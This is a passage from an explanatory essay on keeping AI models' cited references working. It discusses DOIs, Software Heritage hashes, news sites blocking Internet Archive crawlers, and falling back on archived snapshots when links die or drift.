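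Most research papers have a DOI (digital object identifier). For example, the DOI of *Scholarly Context Adrift*, the study of changed pages by Jones and colleagues, is 10.1371/journal.pone.0167475. The part before the slash belongs to the publisher, PLOS, which chose the rest. A central service records the current web address for each DOI and redirects readers to it. When a publisher rebuilds its site, it updates the record so that old citations still work.

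The DOI service stores addresses and descriptions, not the papers themselves. A DOI therefore fails if the publisher shuts down or neglects its records and nobody else takes over the papers. For a 2024 study, *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, Martin Paul Eve looked for more than seven million works with DOIs in the main preservation archives. About 28% did not seem to be in any of them, though many of those are probably still on their publishers' sites.

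A program can also get an error from a working DOI. Martin Klein and Lyudmila Balakireva tested 10,000 DOIs in 2020 and found that publishers' servers responded differently depending on the type of request and the network it came from. An error from a link checker therefore doesn't prove that the paper is gone.

A DOI's registration record normally includes the paper's title, so a program can easily compare that title with the one the model gave. This would catch mistakes like the mismatched PubMed numbers that Alkaissi and McFarlane got from ChatGPT. Crossref, which registers most DOIs for papers, also publishes Retraction Watch's database of retractions, so the same lookup can show whether a journal has withdrawn the paper. The model should copy the DOI from a search result, since a single wrong digit may lead to a different paper.

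Software Heritage, an archive of source code, calculates its identifiers from the code itself. A hash function turns the contents of a file into a string of 40 characters, and a short prefix shows whether the string stands for a file, a folder or a saved state of a whole project. Changing one character of the code changes the string, so an identifier can never point to different code. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the string to check it. A publisher can, however, change the document behind a DOI without changing the DOI.

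The archive may lack the file, though. A model also can't guess a hash, as it sometimes can with a documentation address, so software has to look up the hash.

### Publishers that keep archive crawlers out

Archives can save only the pages that sites let their crawlers read, and more news sites are refusing. Site owners use a public file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted 382 news sites whose files named at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. Of the 382, 342 were local outlets and 93% were in the United States.

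The count in January had been 241. heise's *Fighting AI training* reports growth of more than 50% in a few months, but part of that growth comes from changes in method. By May, Deck and Tameez had added more crawler names to their list and found further sites by checking the files themselves.

An entry in robots.txt is a request, and it doesn't always have an effect. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told the reporters that the archive does not use one of the crawlers on their list. The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would stop following robots.txt altogether (The Intercept, 2023), though heise found signs that it is respecting the recent entries from *El País* and *Le Monde*. The count of 382 sites therefore reflects how many publishers want to keep the archive out, which may differ from how many it is failing to save.

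Some publishers have gone further. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* collects several cases:

- The *New York Times* blocks the archive's crawlers directly as well as naming one in robots.txt.
- The *Guardian* keeps its article pages out of the Wayback Machine's address search but leaves its regional home pages and topic pages in.
- Anyone who looks up the *Des Moines Register* gets a message that the address has been excluded, so even old snapshots are out of reach.

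Reddit announced in 2025 that it would block the archive too. In tests by Rao and colleagues, nearly a fifth of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, so the block could matter a lot for AI answers.

The publishers say they fear that AI companies will collect their articles through the archive. The Internet Archive's help page quotes Deck as saying that none of the publishers could point to a case where this had happened.

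Nobody seems to have measured how much the blocks have reduced coverage. The best-known drop has a different explanation. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine’s Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a ‘Breakdown’* reports that the Wayback Machine showed 1.2 million snapshots of 100 major news home pages from January 1 to May 15, 2025, but only 148,628 from May 17 to October 1, a drop from about 89 snapshots per site per day to about 11. Graham blamed a breakdown in some of the archive's own projects, and said that some later snapshots existed but were not yet in the index.

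The blocks mostly affect new articles, so the damage would show up years from now, when those articles start to disappear. The archive's 95% coverage of links from 2013 doesn't indicate how many links from 2026 it will hold.

### Using archives for a model's references

A model with search could save each page when it cites it. But a deep research agent can cite more than a hundred pages in one answer, and the Wayback Machine limits how many requests a program can make. That limit is one reason *TimeWarp* (2026), a test for web-browsing agents, does not use the archive. An AI company would therefore need an arrangement with the archive or a store of its own. Storing dated copies would be technically easy, since the company has already downloaded the text in order to answer, but publishers might object.

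The answer could then give the dated address beside the live one, as Robust Links does. This protects against content drift as well as dead links, because the user can compare the page the model used with the current page. For an answer from memory, software could retrieve the archived snapshot closest to the model's cutoff. That snapshot would only approximate what the model learned, since the training text may contain a much older version of the page.

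The option that takes the least work is to look for a snapshot only when a link fails. The test by Rao and colleagues already does this lookup to tell stale links from invented ones. The table estimates how this option affects the share of references that are wrong two years after the cutoff, for the earlier worked example with Pew's curve. The estimates ignore content drift and count a snapshot as a working reference.

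| Invented share | No snapshots | Archive holds 40% of dead pages | Archive holds 62% | Archive holds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| 35% | 51% | 45% | 41% | 36% |

Web archives probably hold copies of between 40% and 95% of the pages that models cite. Snapshots help much more when a model invents few references, because an archive has no copy of a page that never existed.

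A fallback triggered only by an error will miss some lost pages. Meehan (2022), in *Diving into Digital Ephemera*, manually checked 217 addresses that the Library of Congress had archived in 2005, when Benedict XVI succeeded John Paul II. The expected content was still there for 52% and had moved for 7%. Of the addresses that returned status 200, and so would not have triggered the fallback, 18% belonged to sites that no longer existed, perhaps because somebody else now owned the address, and another 6% had lost the content. For pages that have moved, Alam and Graham point to FABLE, a project that looks for the new address using search engines, old redirects and patterns in how a site renamed its pages.

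An archived snapshot restores a page's old text, which may no longer be accurate. Suppose a model cites a deleted NumPy manual page for `numpy.histogram`, and the link falls back to a snapshot. The snapshot lists the `normed` parameter just as the model described it, but NumPy removed that parameter in version 1.24, so a reader who uses it in a current installation gets an error. The repaired link may do more harm than a dead one because it makes the outdated advice look well supported.

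The live page is sometimes better than an archived snapshot. A snapshot of the SciPy 1.12.0 release notes from the day they came out would probably not mention the removal of `scipy.histogram`, which the developers added to the notes later. But a programmer who still runs NumPy 1.20 needs the old manual page. Software that falls back on a snapshot should therefore show the snapshot's date and, for a package, the version it describes, and should also look for the current page.
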